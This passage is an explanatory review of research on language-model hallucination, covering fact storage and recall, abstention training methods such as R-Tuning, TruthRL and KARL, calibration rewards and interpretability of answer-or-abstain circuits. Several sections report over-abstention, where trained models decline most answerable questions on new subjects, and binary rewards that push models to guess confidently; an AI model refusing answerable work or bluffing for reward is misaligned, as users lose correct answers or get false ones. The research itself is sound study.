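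### Training only on what the model knows

The opposite approach is to remove unfamiliar facts from the fine-tuning data. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, did this with 3,468 ordinary requests and answers written by volunteers. They split each answer into claims, asked the base model five questions about each claim and deleted those it could not recall consistently. To isolate the effect, they also varied the share of known claims without changing the requests or the number of refusals. They asked each version of Qwen 3 4B for 500 short biographies.

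| Known share of factual claims in training | Refusals | Claims supported by Wikipedia | Supported share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

Raising the proportion of known claims from none to half made almost no difference to the supported share. Removing every unknown claim raised the supported share by 12 points, but the model then refused 43% of the requests and gave fewer correct claims in total. Becker and colleagues accept that their method makes a model more cautious and does not improve its factual accuracy at equal coverage. They do not compare it with a standard model set to abstain equally often, so the method may only have moved the model along its risk-coverage curve.

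### Softer targets and cleaner data

Ordinary training gives the actual next token a target probability of 1 and every other token 0. This pushes the model towards certainty, even about a birthday it cannot work out. Softened labels might give the actual token 0.9 and divide the remaining 0.1 among the others, so that training no longer rewards confidence above 90%. *PRISM* (2026) describes softer targets, including ones taken from another model's predictions, as a way to reduce overconfidence. A fixed target of 0.9 lowers confidence in known and unknown facts alike, so it does little to help a user tell them apart. Targets based on another model's predictions can vary from fact to fact and may be more useful.

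Cleaning the training data can remove errors and biases that a model would otherwise copy. Lamba and colleagues cite models that suggest ravioli or whiskey even in response to Arabic prompts, because Western text dominates their training data. But cleaning does not add missing facts, so the singleton bound still applies. Removing near-duplicates may also delete some of the restatements that help a model learn.

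### Never stored, or stored and not recalled?

Teaching a model more facts will not help much if it has already stored the ones it gets wrong. Calderon and colleagues measured failures to store facts separately from failures to recall stored ones, and the results depended heavily on model size. The version of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion weights had failed to store 85% of the Wikipedia facts, compared with 23% for the version with 27 billion. Over the same range, the share of facts stored but not recalled grew, peaking at 40% without thinking and 33% with it.

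GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored nearly all the facts but could not recall 11–12% of them even with thinking. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% from the least visited. Without thinking, it could recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the most visited pages and 63.3% of those from the least visited. A bigger model or more copies of Wikipedia could therefore correct only a small part of these errors.

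The direction of a question also affects recall. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when questions followed the order of the original text ("Where did Oasis first play?") and 74% when they reversed it ("Which band first played at the Boardwalk?"). Reversed questions were generally no harder in multiple-choice form, so models could recognise answers that they failed to produce. Thinking reduced GPT-5's gap between the two directions from 9 points to 2.

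Jang and colleagues show that a model can fail to retrieve a fact it has stored. One of their small models never gave the right capital in an unfamiliar prompt. When they replaced its activations at the last position before the answer with those from the familiar prompt, accuracy rose from zero to 96%. Earlier practice with other prompt forms made this intervention unnecessary, even when the practice facts were false. Models that had practised on wrong capitals later gave 68% of new capitals correctly in two unfamiliar forms, and practice on currencies raised this to 94%. With practice on plain statements alone, the figure was 1%. Varied training thus gives a model, in part, a way of retrieving facts that also works for facts it has seen in only one form.

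Large commercial models have presumably had plenty of such practice. Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of wording in any of the 13 models they tested, so the extreme failures that Jang and colleagues reported are unlikely to explain many errors in current chatbots. Rarity and direction are more plausible causes. The tests of storage used only Wikipedia, so for facts in specialist papers or local records, the larger problem may still be that models haven't stored them.

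### Keeping facts outside the ordinary weights

A model can be trained to consult a database as it writes, instead of holding every fact in the weights it also uses for grammar and reasoning. If asked about PGGB, such a model would start its sentence, write a query with the subject "PGGB" and the relation "stands for", and pause. The database would return "PanGenome Graph Builder", and the model would continue its sentence. In training, developers can exclude the returned words from the loss, so that the model learns to make the query instead of memorising the answer. In ordinary retrieval, by contrast, developers usually add the search to a finished model that has already learned to answer from memory.

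Developers can also build a separate memory table into the network. At certain layers, the model turns its activations h into a query q and compares it with a large set of stored keys kᵢ. It selects the few best matches and adds their values vᵢ to the activations:

h′ = h + ∑ wᵢvᵢ

The weights wᵢ are larger for closer matches, so training on a new fact changes only a few rows of the table. If Kaplan and colleagues are right about interference, this should protect older facts, as long as similar names use different rows. But the table has a best match for every query, even one about a person absent from the training data. A database, by contrast, can return nothing, which gives the system a clear reason to abstain.

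Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle*, use a database to check answers as well as to supply facts. Their knowledge graph holds 118,047 statements about American rivers, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object. For each question, the system

1. retrieves the relevant part of the graph;
2. has a language model write an answer from it;
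3. splits the answer into claims of the same three-part form;
4. looks for each claim in the graph;
5. checks it against rules, for example that a river's source must be higher than its mouth.

If any claim fails, the user gets "I don't know".

The system answered 89.1% of the river questions correctly and gave no false answers to questions the graph could not support. The same design scored 89.0% on 595 questions about which philosophers influenced others. Ordinary retrieval scored 89.5% on the river questions, so the check helped by blocking unsupported answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without any documents scored 50.1%.

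The experiment cannot establish Ackermann and Emanuilov's claim that the check is necessary and sufficient for domains with structured knowledge. A filter that passes only statements found in the graph cannot produce a statement missing from it, so the perfect score follows largely from the design. The evaluation also assumes that the system extracts every claim correctly, which is hard with ordinary prose. A language model filled in about 15% of the graph's attributes, and a wrong entry would let a false answer pass. The rules caught only half of the contradictory claims. Each condition was run once, and the number of questions ranged from about 4,000 to 24,000.

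The comparison with fine-tuning is even weaker. Gemma 3 4B's accuracy fell from 16.7% to 8.5% after training on the whole question set. A model that gets more than 90% of its training questions wrong has barely learned them, so the result suggests a poor training run more than a limit of fine-tuning. The study still shows that a small, well-defined domain can support strict checking, but building such a graph for everything people ask a chatbot would be much harder.

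### Facts that no corpus contains

Restating must be repeated for each new collection of documents. Lin and colleagues' method worked on both encyclopedia articles and financial filings, but the model had to be trained on each collection to learn its facts. The database designs also need updating for each new collection, though adding an entry takes less work than generating thousands of restatements. Practice in retrieving facts carries over more widely, at least in small models.

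None of this supplies a birthday that nobody has published or the result of a match that has not been played. Restating every fact that appears only once in the training data would lower the measured singleton rate, but not the number of people whose birthdays are missing, because the copies are not new samples from the world. Lin and colleagues' best single method still left a third of the SimpleWikiQA questions without a correct answer, even after the model had trained on billions of words about the right documents.

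Partial knowledge may encourage guessing, as the results on HalluHard's questions about obscure real papers suggested. Better knowledge is a systematic remedy for the facts it covers, and it leaves a model fewer questions to guess on. But a model trained to always answer will still answer the questions its knowledge doesn't cover.

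## Can a model be trained to say when it does not know?

Ordinary post-training does little to encourage a model to say when it does not know. Developers can change this with training examples that express doubt, or with rewards that penalize a wrong answer more than declining to answer. Both methods reduce hallucination on questions like those in the training data. On other subjects, some of the trained models decline to answer most of the questions they used to get right.

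### When a guess pays

Suppose a reward gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and takes away L points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns p − (1 − p)L points on average. That is better than abstaining only when

p > L/(1 + L)

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. If L is 1, the model should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right. This threshold rises to 75% if L is 3 and 90% if L is 9. If abstaining earns a points instead of 0, the threshold is (a + L)/(1 + L). Zong and colleagues' I-CALM prompt sets a to 0.4 and L to 1, so its threshold is 70%.

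With a binary reward, L is 0. The break-even chance is then also 0, so guessing never lowers the score, as with the usual benchmark scoring. A random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than the 0 for "I don't know". Some researchers give 1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else, including abstention. This creates the same incentive to guess, because abstaining scores the same as a wrong answer.

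Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) show this effect in *KARL*. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. Before training, with a prompt that allowed it to abstain, the model got 23% right and 44.5% wrong and abstained on the rest. After reinforcement learning with a binary reward, it got 37% right and 63% wrong and never abstained. Developers train models this way for the gain in accuracy, but the loss of every abstention fits AbstentionBench's finding that models tuned for reasoning abstain less.

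Raising L does not guarantee that the model will abstain on the right questions. The model can follow the break-even rule only if something in its activations differs between the questions it will get right and those it will get wrong. Without such a signal, training can change how often the model abstains, but it cannot improve which questions it abstains on.

### Teaching doubt by example

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) changed the training examples, not the reward. They asked a model every question in a training set and compared its answers with the key. After each question and its correct answer, they added a follow-up asking whether the model was sure. The training text then continued "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. The model therefore also trained on facts it had just failed to recall, which Gekhman and colleagues later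 found can damage other knowledge. In a variant, an expression of doubt replaces the answer, and some later comparisons call that version R-Tuning.

The original tests used models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. On three sets of questions with no valid answer, such as questions about invented concepts, the R-Tuned models refused to answer 87–99% of the time, compared with 1–35% for conventionally fine-tuned models. But these sets contained no answerable questions, so they could not show how often the models refused questions they could have answered.

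An independent test found a serious problem with false abstention. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, trained Llama 3 8B with R-Tuning on one collection of factual questions and tested it on others. Accuracy on new questions from the training collection fell from 48.8% to 40.5%, which may be acceptable in exchange for fewer errors. But it fell from 68.4% to 26.3% on the trivia collection TriviaQA, and from 65.3% to 14.6% on school science questions. The model had learned to express doubt, but did so far too often on unfamiliar material.

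An and Xu blame the labels, which treat a whole question as known or unknown. Their method has the model answer each question ten times and groups the answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does. Each answer includes the word "sure" or "unsure". The model earns a reward for "sure" when at least five of the ten answers agree with that answer, and for "unsure" when fewer do. A separate reward for correct answers discourages the model from settling on a single wrong one. With this method, accuracy fell only to 61.7% on TriviaQA and 52.4% on the science questions.

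Much of that improvement seems to come from reinforcement learning. An and Xu got 24.0% accuracy on TriviaQA when they used semantic entropy to label whole questions and fine-tuned on the labels. Reinforcement learning on the same data raised accuracy to 47.3%, and labeling each answer separately raised it to 61.7%. The method still treats agreement among a model's answers as a sign of knowledge, so a model that repeats the same misconception ten times is rewarded for saying "sure".

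### Keeping the reliable part of an answer

A long answer is often partly right, so a model that declines to give any of it also withholds the correct part. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) describes a way to train a model only on the parts it gets right. The researchers prompt a pretrained model for an answer and split the answer into fragments, such as single facts in a biography or single steps in a calculation. A larger model then checks the fragments against a reference. In biographies, the researchers delete the wrong facts. In mathematics, medicine and code, where they assume that each step builds on earlier ones, they replace everything from the first error onward with "Unsure from here". They then fine-tune the pretrained model on the edited answers.

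One of their examples asks what fraction of a rectangle a triangle covers if both have a base of 8 and a height of 5. If the model correctly works out areas of 20 and 40 but then gives the fraction as "20 square units", the edited answer keeps both areas and ends with "Unsure from here". The researchers control how cautious the finished model is by sampling several answers to each question and choosing a better or worse one to edit. Worse samples leave shorter training answers, which teach the model to stop sooner.

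They tested HALT on four models and four kinds of task. The table compares it with standard fine-tuning by F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of correctness (the share of the model's fragments that are right) and completeness (the number of right fragments divided by the number a full answer needs).

| F1, standard → HALT | Biographies | Mathematics | Medicine | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.23 → 0.28 | 0.30 → 0.35 | 0.70 → 0.68 | 0.33 → 0.35 |
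| Llama 3 70B | 0.26 → 0.33 | 0.68 → 0.68 | 0.80 → 0.81 | 0.44 → 0.41 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.14 → 0.13 | 0.31 → 0.28 | 0.69 → 0.66 | 0.33 → 0.34 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.15 → 0.09 | 0.42 → 0.41 | 0.71 → 0.74 | 0.34 → 0.44 |

HALT scored higher than standard fine-tuning in eight of the sixteen cases and lower in seven, and many of the differences are within the margin of error. When completeness is measured against what the pretrained model could already get right, it matched or beat standard fine-tuning in every case. HALT is therefore good at keeping the correct information a model can already produce, but a user who needs a full answer often gains little.

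The researchers also tuned one Llama 3 70B model for high correctness on all four tasks together. It got 87% of its fragments right, up from 51% with standard fine-tuning. But its answers contained only 25% of the fragments a full answer needed, a little over half the share with standard fine-tuning. Another version keeps doubtful steps in the answer but marks them as uncertain, which suits a programmer who would rather check a line of code than write it.

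As a control equivalent to random abstention, the researchers also trained models on answers with fragments cut at random from the end until they were as short as HALT's. HALT had a higher F1 than this control for all four models in biographies, mathematics and code. In medicine, the control did slightly better on the two Llama models and HALT did slightly better on the other two, so HALT's choice of what to leave out added little there. The researchers trained and tested the models on the same four kinds of task, so the results can't show whether the caution would carry over to other tasks, such as answering legal questions.

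### Comparing answers within a group

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so L is 1 and the break-even chance is 50%. They use a reinforcement learning algorithm called GRPO, which samples a group of answers to the same question and scores each one relative to the others. The relative score, or advantage, is

A = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

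Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model answers the question about PGGB four times:

| Sampled answer | Binary reward | Advantage | TruthRL reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGenome Graph Builder | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.51 |
| I don't know | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Perfect Guard Group Buy | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |
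| Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |

The binary reward discourages "I don't know" exactly as much as the two invented answers. With TruthRL's reward, the group's mean is −0.25, so an abstention worth 0 is above average and becomes more likely. If the group had two right answers and one wrong one, the mean would be +0.25 and abstaining would become less likely. Abstaining becomes more likely whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones, which is the 50% rule applied to a sample.

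Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. Without retrieved documents, TruthRL cut Llama 3.1 8B's average error rate across the four sets from 53.1% to 20.5%, while its average accuracy hardly changed (32.1% to 31.0%). The binary reward gave 36.7% accuracy and a 63.3% error rate. With retrieved documents, TruthRL raised accuracy from 37.7% to 44.4% and cut errors from 54.1% to 18.8%.

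The researchers also varied the points for abstaining in CRAG runs with documents. The model abstained more often when abstaining earned more points, as the break-even rule predicts. It abstained on 15.4% of questions at −0.5 points, where the break-even chance is 25%, and on 24.0% at 0 points. At 0.5 points, where the break-even chance is 75%, it abstained on 33.7%. Raising the points from 0 to 0.5 avoided 3.6 wrong answers per hundred questions but lost about 6 right ones.

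School mathematics problems are a harder test of whether this caution carries over, because the TruthRL model was trained only on factual questions. It abstained on 2.7% of the problems, and its accuracy rose from 83.0% to 84.6%. When Wei and colleagues trained a model on the same factual questions with the "I don't know" version of R-Tuning, it abstained on 91.3% of the problems and got 2.4% right. Reinforcement learning thus avoided such extreme false abstention, at least for this model and test.

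### Groups with only errors and abstentions

Gao and colleagues found that the same reward can fail badly on harder training questions. If the PGGB group had contained two invented answers, two abstentions and no correct answer, the rewards would have been −1, −1, 0 and 0. Their mean would be −0.5 and their standard deviation 0.5, giving each abstention an advantage of +1 and each invented answer −1. Reducing the penalty from 1 point to 0.1 would not help, because dividing by the standard deviation would bring the advantages back to +1 and −1.

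Early in training, the most common groups of answers that could teach the models when to abstain were those containing only errors and abstentions. These groups push the model to abstain before it has learned which questions it can answer. With small training batches, Llama 3.1 8B soon abstained on every question. All the answers in a group then earned the same reward, so every advantage was zero and learning stopped. Gao and colleagues call this the abstention trap. It closely resembles what happened to the maze network that Arora and colleagues trained, which went to its safe square every time.

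KARL has the model sample a group of responses to each question, and the reward for abstaining depends on whether any of them is right. A right answer earns 1 point and an error loses 1. Abstaining loses 1 point if the group contains a right answer and earns 1 if it doesn't. Because the model samples new groups throughout training, the reward follows changes in what it can answer.

KARL also divides training into two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a binary reward and the other half use the new reward. Under the binary reward, groups of answers containing only errors and abstentions have no effect on training. This mix lets the model improve its answers without forgetting how to abstain. In the second stage, every question uses the new reward. When Gao and colleagues used only the binary reward in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining entirely, and the second stage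 couldn't restore abstention because the model no longer produced any abstentions to reward.

The table gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. All training used Natural Questions, so BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, tests whether the training carries over to a new subject.

| Right / wrong / abstained | Llama, Natural Questions | Llama, BioASQ | Qwen, Natural Questions |
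|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, prompted to abstain if unsure | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 55.8 / 43.9 / 0.3 | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5 |
| R-Tuning | 24.8 / 18.4 / 56.8 | 27.9 / 6.5 / 65.6 | 9.3 / 3.3 / 87.4 |
| Binary reward | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0 | 66.0 / 34.0 / 0 | 37.0 / 63.0 / 0 |
| TruthRL's reward | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 39.0 / 4.0 / 57.0 | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 | 57.7 / 9.5 / 32.8 | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5 |

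KARL's most impressive result was for Llama on BioASQ, where it prevented more than three-quarters of the original model's errors while slightly increasing the number of right answers. TruthRL's reward lowered accuracy by 17 points on the same test. It also made Llama abstain on 28% of a varied set of reasoning problems, compared with 11% for KARL.

The comparison with TruthRL is less clear for Qwen. The KARL model gave 14.4 more right answers per hundred questions than the TruthRL model, but also 19.1 more wrong ones. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, as in TruthRL's reward, the TruthRL model did better.

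KARL's reward helps explain the extra errors because it sets a lower threshold for answering. Suppose the model samples eight responses to a question, and seven of them are attempts that each have probability p of being right. If the eighth is an abstention, it gains a point only if all seven attempts are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)⁷, and otherwise loses a point. If the eighth is also an attempt, it gains a point with probability p and otherwise loses one. Answering therefore has the higher expected reward when p is greater than (1 − p)⁷, or above about 20%. Some of KARL's advantage in coverage probably comes from guessing more often, and Gao and colleagues do not compare KARL with a confidence threshold on the original model at equal coverage.

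### Rewarding honest confidence

A model that only answers or abstains has a fixed level of caution, but a doctor and a quiz player want different levels. If the model also gave the probability that its answer is right, each of them could decide how high that probability must be before they rely on the answer. This works only if training rewards the model for reporting its real chance of being right.

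Squared error has this property. Let q be the confidence that the model states, and let c be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is p, the average value of (q − c)² is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

If a model gives confidence q in an answer that has probability p of being right, its average squared error is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on q, so the error is smallest when q equals p. For example, a model with a 60% chance of being right has an average squared error of 0.24 if it gives its confidence as 60% and 0.33 if it gives it as 90%.

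If a model were rewarded only for low squared error between its stated confidence and its correctness, it could score perfectly by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by adding a point for a correct answer. The reward is c − (q − c)², where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If q matches the answer's probability of being correct, p, the reward averages p², so the answer most likely to be correct also has the highest average reward.

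They also prove that not every scoring rule that favours reporting the true probability works here. The logarithmic rule, for example, gives a penalty of −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would average 0.5 for correctness minus a penalty of 0.69, or −0.19. The model would therefore do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which would score 0.

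Damani and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on questions that came with several paragraphs of text, some of which lacked the necessary evidence. Accuracy was almost the same with their reward (62.1%) as with a binary reward (63.0%), but the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 3 points instead of 37. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 21 points with their reward, 46 with the binary reward and 40 for the untrained model. So on new subjects their reward improved calibration and the binary reward made it worse, but a gap of 21 points is still too large for readers to take the percentages literally.

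Most of the gains do not depend on asking the model to think about its uncertainty. When the researchers gave that instruction to the model trained with a binary reward, its gap on the original questions fell only from 37 points to 34. When they removed the instruction from their own model, its gap rose from 3 points to 9.

Separate classifiers trained to judge the binary-reward model's answers are harder to beat. After training on the reading questions, Damani and colleagues' model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 68% of the time on new subjects, compared with 58–60% for the classifiers. After training on mathematics, the classifiers did better on mathematics (78% against 67%) but slightly worse on other subjects. A short round of supervised training beforehand raised their model's score on mathematics to 78% too, but lowered its accuracy on other subjects from 50.9%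 to 43.8%.

### From mathematics to obscure facts

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derived the same reward from the break-even rule. They first stated a threshold t in the prompt, varied it at random during training, and set the penalty for an error to t/(1 − t), so that answering breaks even when the chance of being right is exactly t. But Qwen3 4B abstained about equally often at every threshold, and too often even at a threshold of 0, where wrong answers carried no penalty.

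Wu and colleagues then had the model state its confidence q, and the system abstained whenever q was below t. They rescaled the points so that a right answer scored 1, an error −1 and an abstention 2t − 1, which means that answering and abstaining break even when the chance of being right is t. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, this reward is 2qc − q², where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for an error. Because c² = c, that equals c − (q − c)², the reward that Damani and colleagues used. In effect, the squared-error reward trains the model for every possible penalty at once, and a user can choose the threshold afterwards.

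After training on mathematics, the model gave higher confidence to a right answer than to a wrong one 90% of the time on 100 very hard competition problems, compared with 79% with a binary reward and 71% for the much larger GPT-5. Its accuracy was 39.5%, slightly above the 36.1% with the binary reward but well below GPT-5's 68%.

The same model answered SimpleQA's short factual questions with no further training. It got only 5.8% right, about the same as before, but its calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46, and it ranked a right answer above a wrong one 70% of the time, up from 56%. So some ability to recognise likely errors carried over from mathematics to obscure facts. The calibration error was close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.45 but clearly higher than Grok-4's 0.31 and GPT-5's 0.10, although Wu and colleagues describe it as on par with larger models, including Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

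A calibration error of 0.46 is also poor for a model that is so often wrong, since stating 0% confidence in every answer would have given an error of about 0.06. With a 50% threshold, the trained model chose correctly between answering and abstaining on 54% of the questions, whereas always abstaining would have been correct on 94%. Since the model knew so few answers, it must still have answered at least 40% of all the questions wrongly. The transfer is real, but too weak for anyone to use the mathematics-trained model's confidence as it stands on factual questions.

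Wu and colleagues extend the method to the steps of a solution, using only the final answer to decide the reward. Multiplying the steps' confidences can hide overconfidence, because a wrong solution with ten steps rated at 80% each gets a suitably low overall confidence of 11%, even though every step looks fairly safe. Using the lowest step confidence as the overall confidence worked better, because the model then had to identify its weakest step. The trained model gave a right step higher confidence than a wrong one 79% of the time, up from 62%, so readers could use its confidence to choose which parts of a long solution to check.

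### Does training beat a threshold?

Every method here takes more work to build than a threshold on the original model's confidence, so it needs to perform better than that threshold. Zhang, Diao and colleagues reported that a version of R-Tuning ranked answers better than agreement among ten samples from a conventionally fine-tuned model did. Zhang, Wang and colleagues later found that semantic entropy on models not trained to abstain outperformed R-Tuning, and that TruthRL was no better than semantic entropy at choosing when to abstain.

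In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues compared three ways of deciding when Qwen3 14B should abstain, in October 2026. The first used reinforcement learning to train the model to answer or abstain, with four variants of the reward and sampling scheme. In the second, the original model judged whether its own answer was true, and the researchers calibrated that judgement on 500 other questions before applying a threshold. The third also left the original model unchanged but trained a separate selector to predict from the question and answer whether the answer was right.

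The researchers trained and calibrated everything on TriviaQA, then tested it on new TriviaQA questions and on Natural Questions. A right answer scored 1 − t points, a wrong answer lost t points, and an abstention scored 0, so answering was better on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right was above t. The table averages results for thresholds of 65% and 85% and shows the variant of reinforcement learning that scored best.

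| | TriviaQA: points | Coverage | Selective error | Natural Questions: points | Coverage | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Calibrated threshold on the original model | 0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Separate selector | 0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 | 9.5% | 43.0% |
| Always abstaining | 0 | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – |

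On TriviaQA, the model trained with reinforcement learning had higher coverage and slightly lower selective error than the calibrated threshold, but it earned fewer points because it barely adjusted to the required confidence. When the required confidence rose from 65% to 85%, the trained model's coverage fell by only 2 percentage points, so it kept giving answers that were too risky under the stricter penalty. The calibrated threshold's coverage fell from 40% to almost zero.

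The evidence against reinforcement learning is weak, however. Terven and colleagues did not plan a statistical test comparing it with the threshold, and results varied a lot between training runs. They also give one reason the training may have worked poorly. If every sampled response to a question attempts an answer, a higher threshold lowers all the rewards by the same amount. Subtracting the group's average then removes the effect of the threshold, and the model learns nothing about when the risk is too high. In earlier runs, a reward that penalized errors clearly beat a binary reward on this scoring, so changing L matters even if it does not beat a good threshold.

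The selector's advantage on TriviaQA was much more secure. It appeared in all three training runs and remained after a partial check of the grading, which found that the automatic grader had marked 40 of 150 reviewed answers wrong when they were right. A control that used the same training labels only to adjust the original confidence score did no better than the ordinary threshold. The selector must therefore have learned something about the questions and answers that the original score did not capture.

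On Natural Questions, every method scored below a model that never answered. The selector still ranked right answers above wrong ones 79% of the time, compared with 65% for the original score, but the confidence levels calibrated on TriviaQA were too high for the new questions. A developer could correct that by recalibrating on a few hundred questions of the new type, as long as users' questions keep coming from the same mix.

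The strongest thresholds, which use semantic entropy, require several answers to every question, while a model trained to abstain or to state its confidence needs to generate only one. For a service with millions of users, that reduction in computation could justify training even if the two approaches were equally good at choosing when to abstain. However, it would not make up for the false abstentions that R-Tuning produced on unfamiliar subjects.

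## What happens inside a model when it makes something up, and can that be used in training?

Many models' activations differ between questions they can answer and questions they can't. Training a model to abstain requires this difference, but models that have it still often try to answer the questions they can't. The difference is clear when a model guesses about an unfamiliar subject but much fainter when it follows a misleading association about a familiar one, which limits what training on this difference can achieve.

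### Familiar names

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, answers a question about a person. They looked for features, which are recurring patterns in the model's activations that correspond to something recognisable, such as a sport or an unfamiliar name. They then traced how these features strengthened or weakened one another.

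When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure. A group of "can't answer" features was active. These features appear to switch on by default whenever a user asks the assistant a question, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the model was asked about Michael Jordan, features for well-known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered basketball.

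The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly. When they switched on the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they weakened the same features for Jordan, the model sometimes expressed uncertainty.

The circuit can also fail without interference. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it said it could not name one with confidence. Karpathy's name had weakly activated some of the features for known people and answers, and when the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The model had evidently treated a familiar name as a sign that it could answer. This would also explain why the models in *HalluHard* hallucinated more about obscure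 real papers than about invented ones.

The evidence comes from a few prompts to one model, and the changes had to be large compared with the features' normal strength. Switching on the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, so the circuit is only part of the explanation. But Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Awareness and Hallucinations in Language Models*, had already found patterns that indicate whether a model recognises an athlete or a film. Adding these patterns to the activations could make a model refuse questions about things it knew.

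Haiku's default of not answering seems to come from post-training. When the researchers gave it the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format, it continued with "Pickleball". In the training data, such a sentence nearly always ends with a sport, so pretraining rewards a plausible guess.

### A correction that comes too late

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the balance between answering and abstaining just before a model writes its first word. They tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three datasets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions have no known answer, some come with a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and some need several documents, one of which is missing.

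Before a model picks a token, it gives every possible token a score, called a logit. Nguyen and colleagues define a margin

Δ = z_c − z_a

where z_a is the highest score among tokens that begin an expression such as "I don't know", and z_c is the highest score among all other tokens. The model leans towards answering if Δ is zero or more and towards abstaining if it is negative. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, which made the leading answer token about 26 times as likely as the leading abstention token (e³·²⁵ ≈ 26). The sign of the margin matched what the models went on to write 97.6% of the time.

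On average, the margin was higher for a random answerable question than for a random unanswerable one 81% of the time, so the models had some information about which questions were answerable. Yet the margin favored answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. That share ranged from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

To find out where the preference comes from, the researchers used the fact that a model's final activations are a sum of the outputs of its components, which are its attention heads and feed-forward layers. The margin is therefore also a sum:

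Δ = κ + ∑ vₖ

Here vₖ is the contribution of component k, and κ covers a few remaining terms. The researchers gave each component a dial between 0 and 1, and an algorithm adjusted all the dials together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They repeated this while pushing every dial towards 0, and again while pushing every dial towards 1. Most dials followed the push. The researchers classed components whose dials stayed near 1 despite the push towards 0 as promoting answers, and those whose dials stayed near 0 despite the push towards 1 as promoting abstention. The two groups made up a median of 5.2% of a model's components.

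The components that promote answers tend to come earlier. Even when the model ends up abstaining, the running total moves towards answering over roughly the first 80% of the layers, then drops sharply. When the model answers an unanswerable question, the total keeps rising until about 90% of the way through, then drops too little to become negative.

An obvious remedy is to strengthen the components that promote abstention. Nguyen and colleagues tried this, multiplying the components' outputs by up to 3:

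| | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Abstention components strengthened | 19.7% | 41.5% |
| Answering components strengthened | 41.8% | 21.0% |

Strengthening the abstention components prevented about as many good answers as bad ones. Even multiplying the components' outputs by 1,000 did not stop the models from answering some unanswerable questions. Each layer rescales its input, so beyond a certain strength only the direction of a component's output matters, and these directions do not reliably make the models abstain.

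The way the researchers chose the components suggests why. A dial closes when its component shifts the margin towards answering more on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. A component can therefore push the model towards abstaining overall, but do so more on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. Turning up such a component makes the model abstain more often without making it better at recognizing when it should.

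Reading the components worked much better than strengthening them. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network to predict from the circuit's contributions whether a question was answerable. It chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin, and the share of answerable questions it declined fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. A similar network that read randomly chosen components from outside the circuit scored 69.4%. The trained network, along with networks built the same way for two larger models, also beat the margin for all 12 models on two new collections of questions, by 6.9 points on average.

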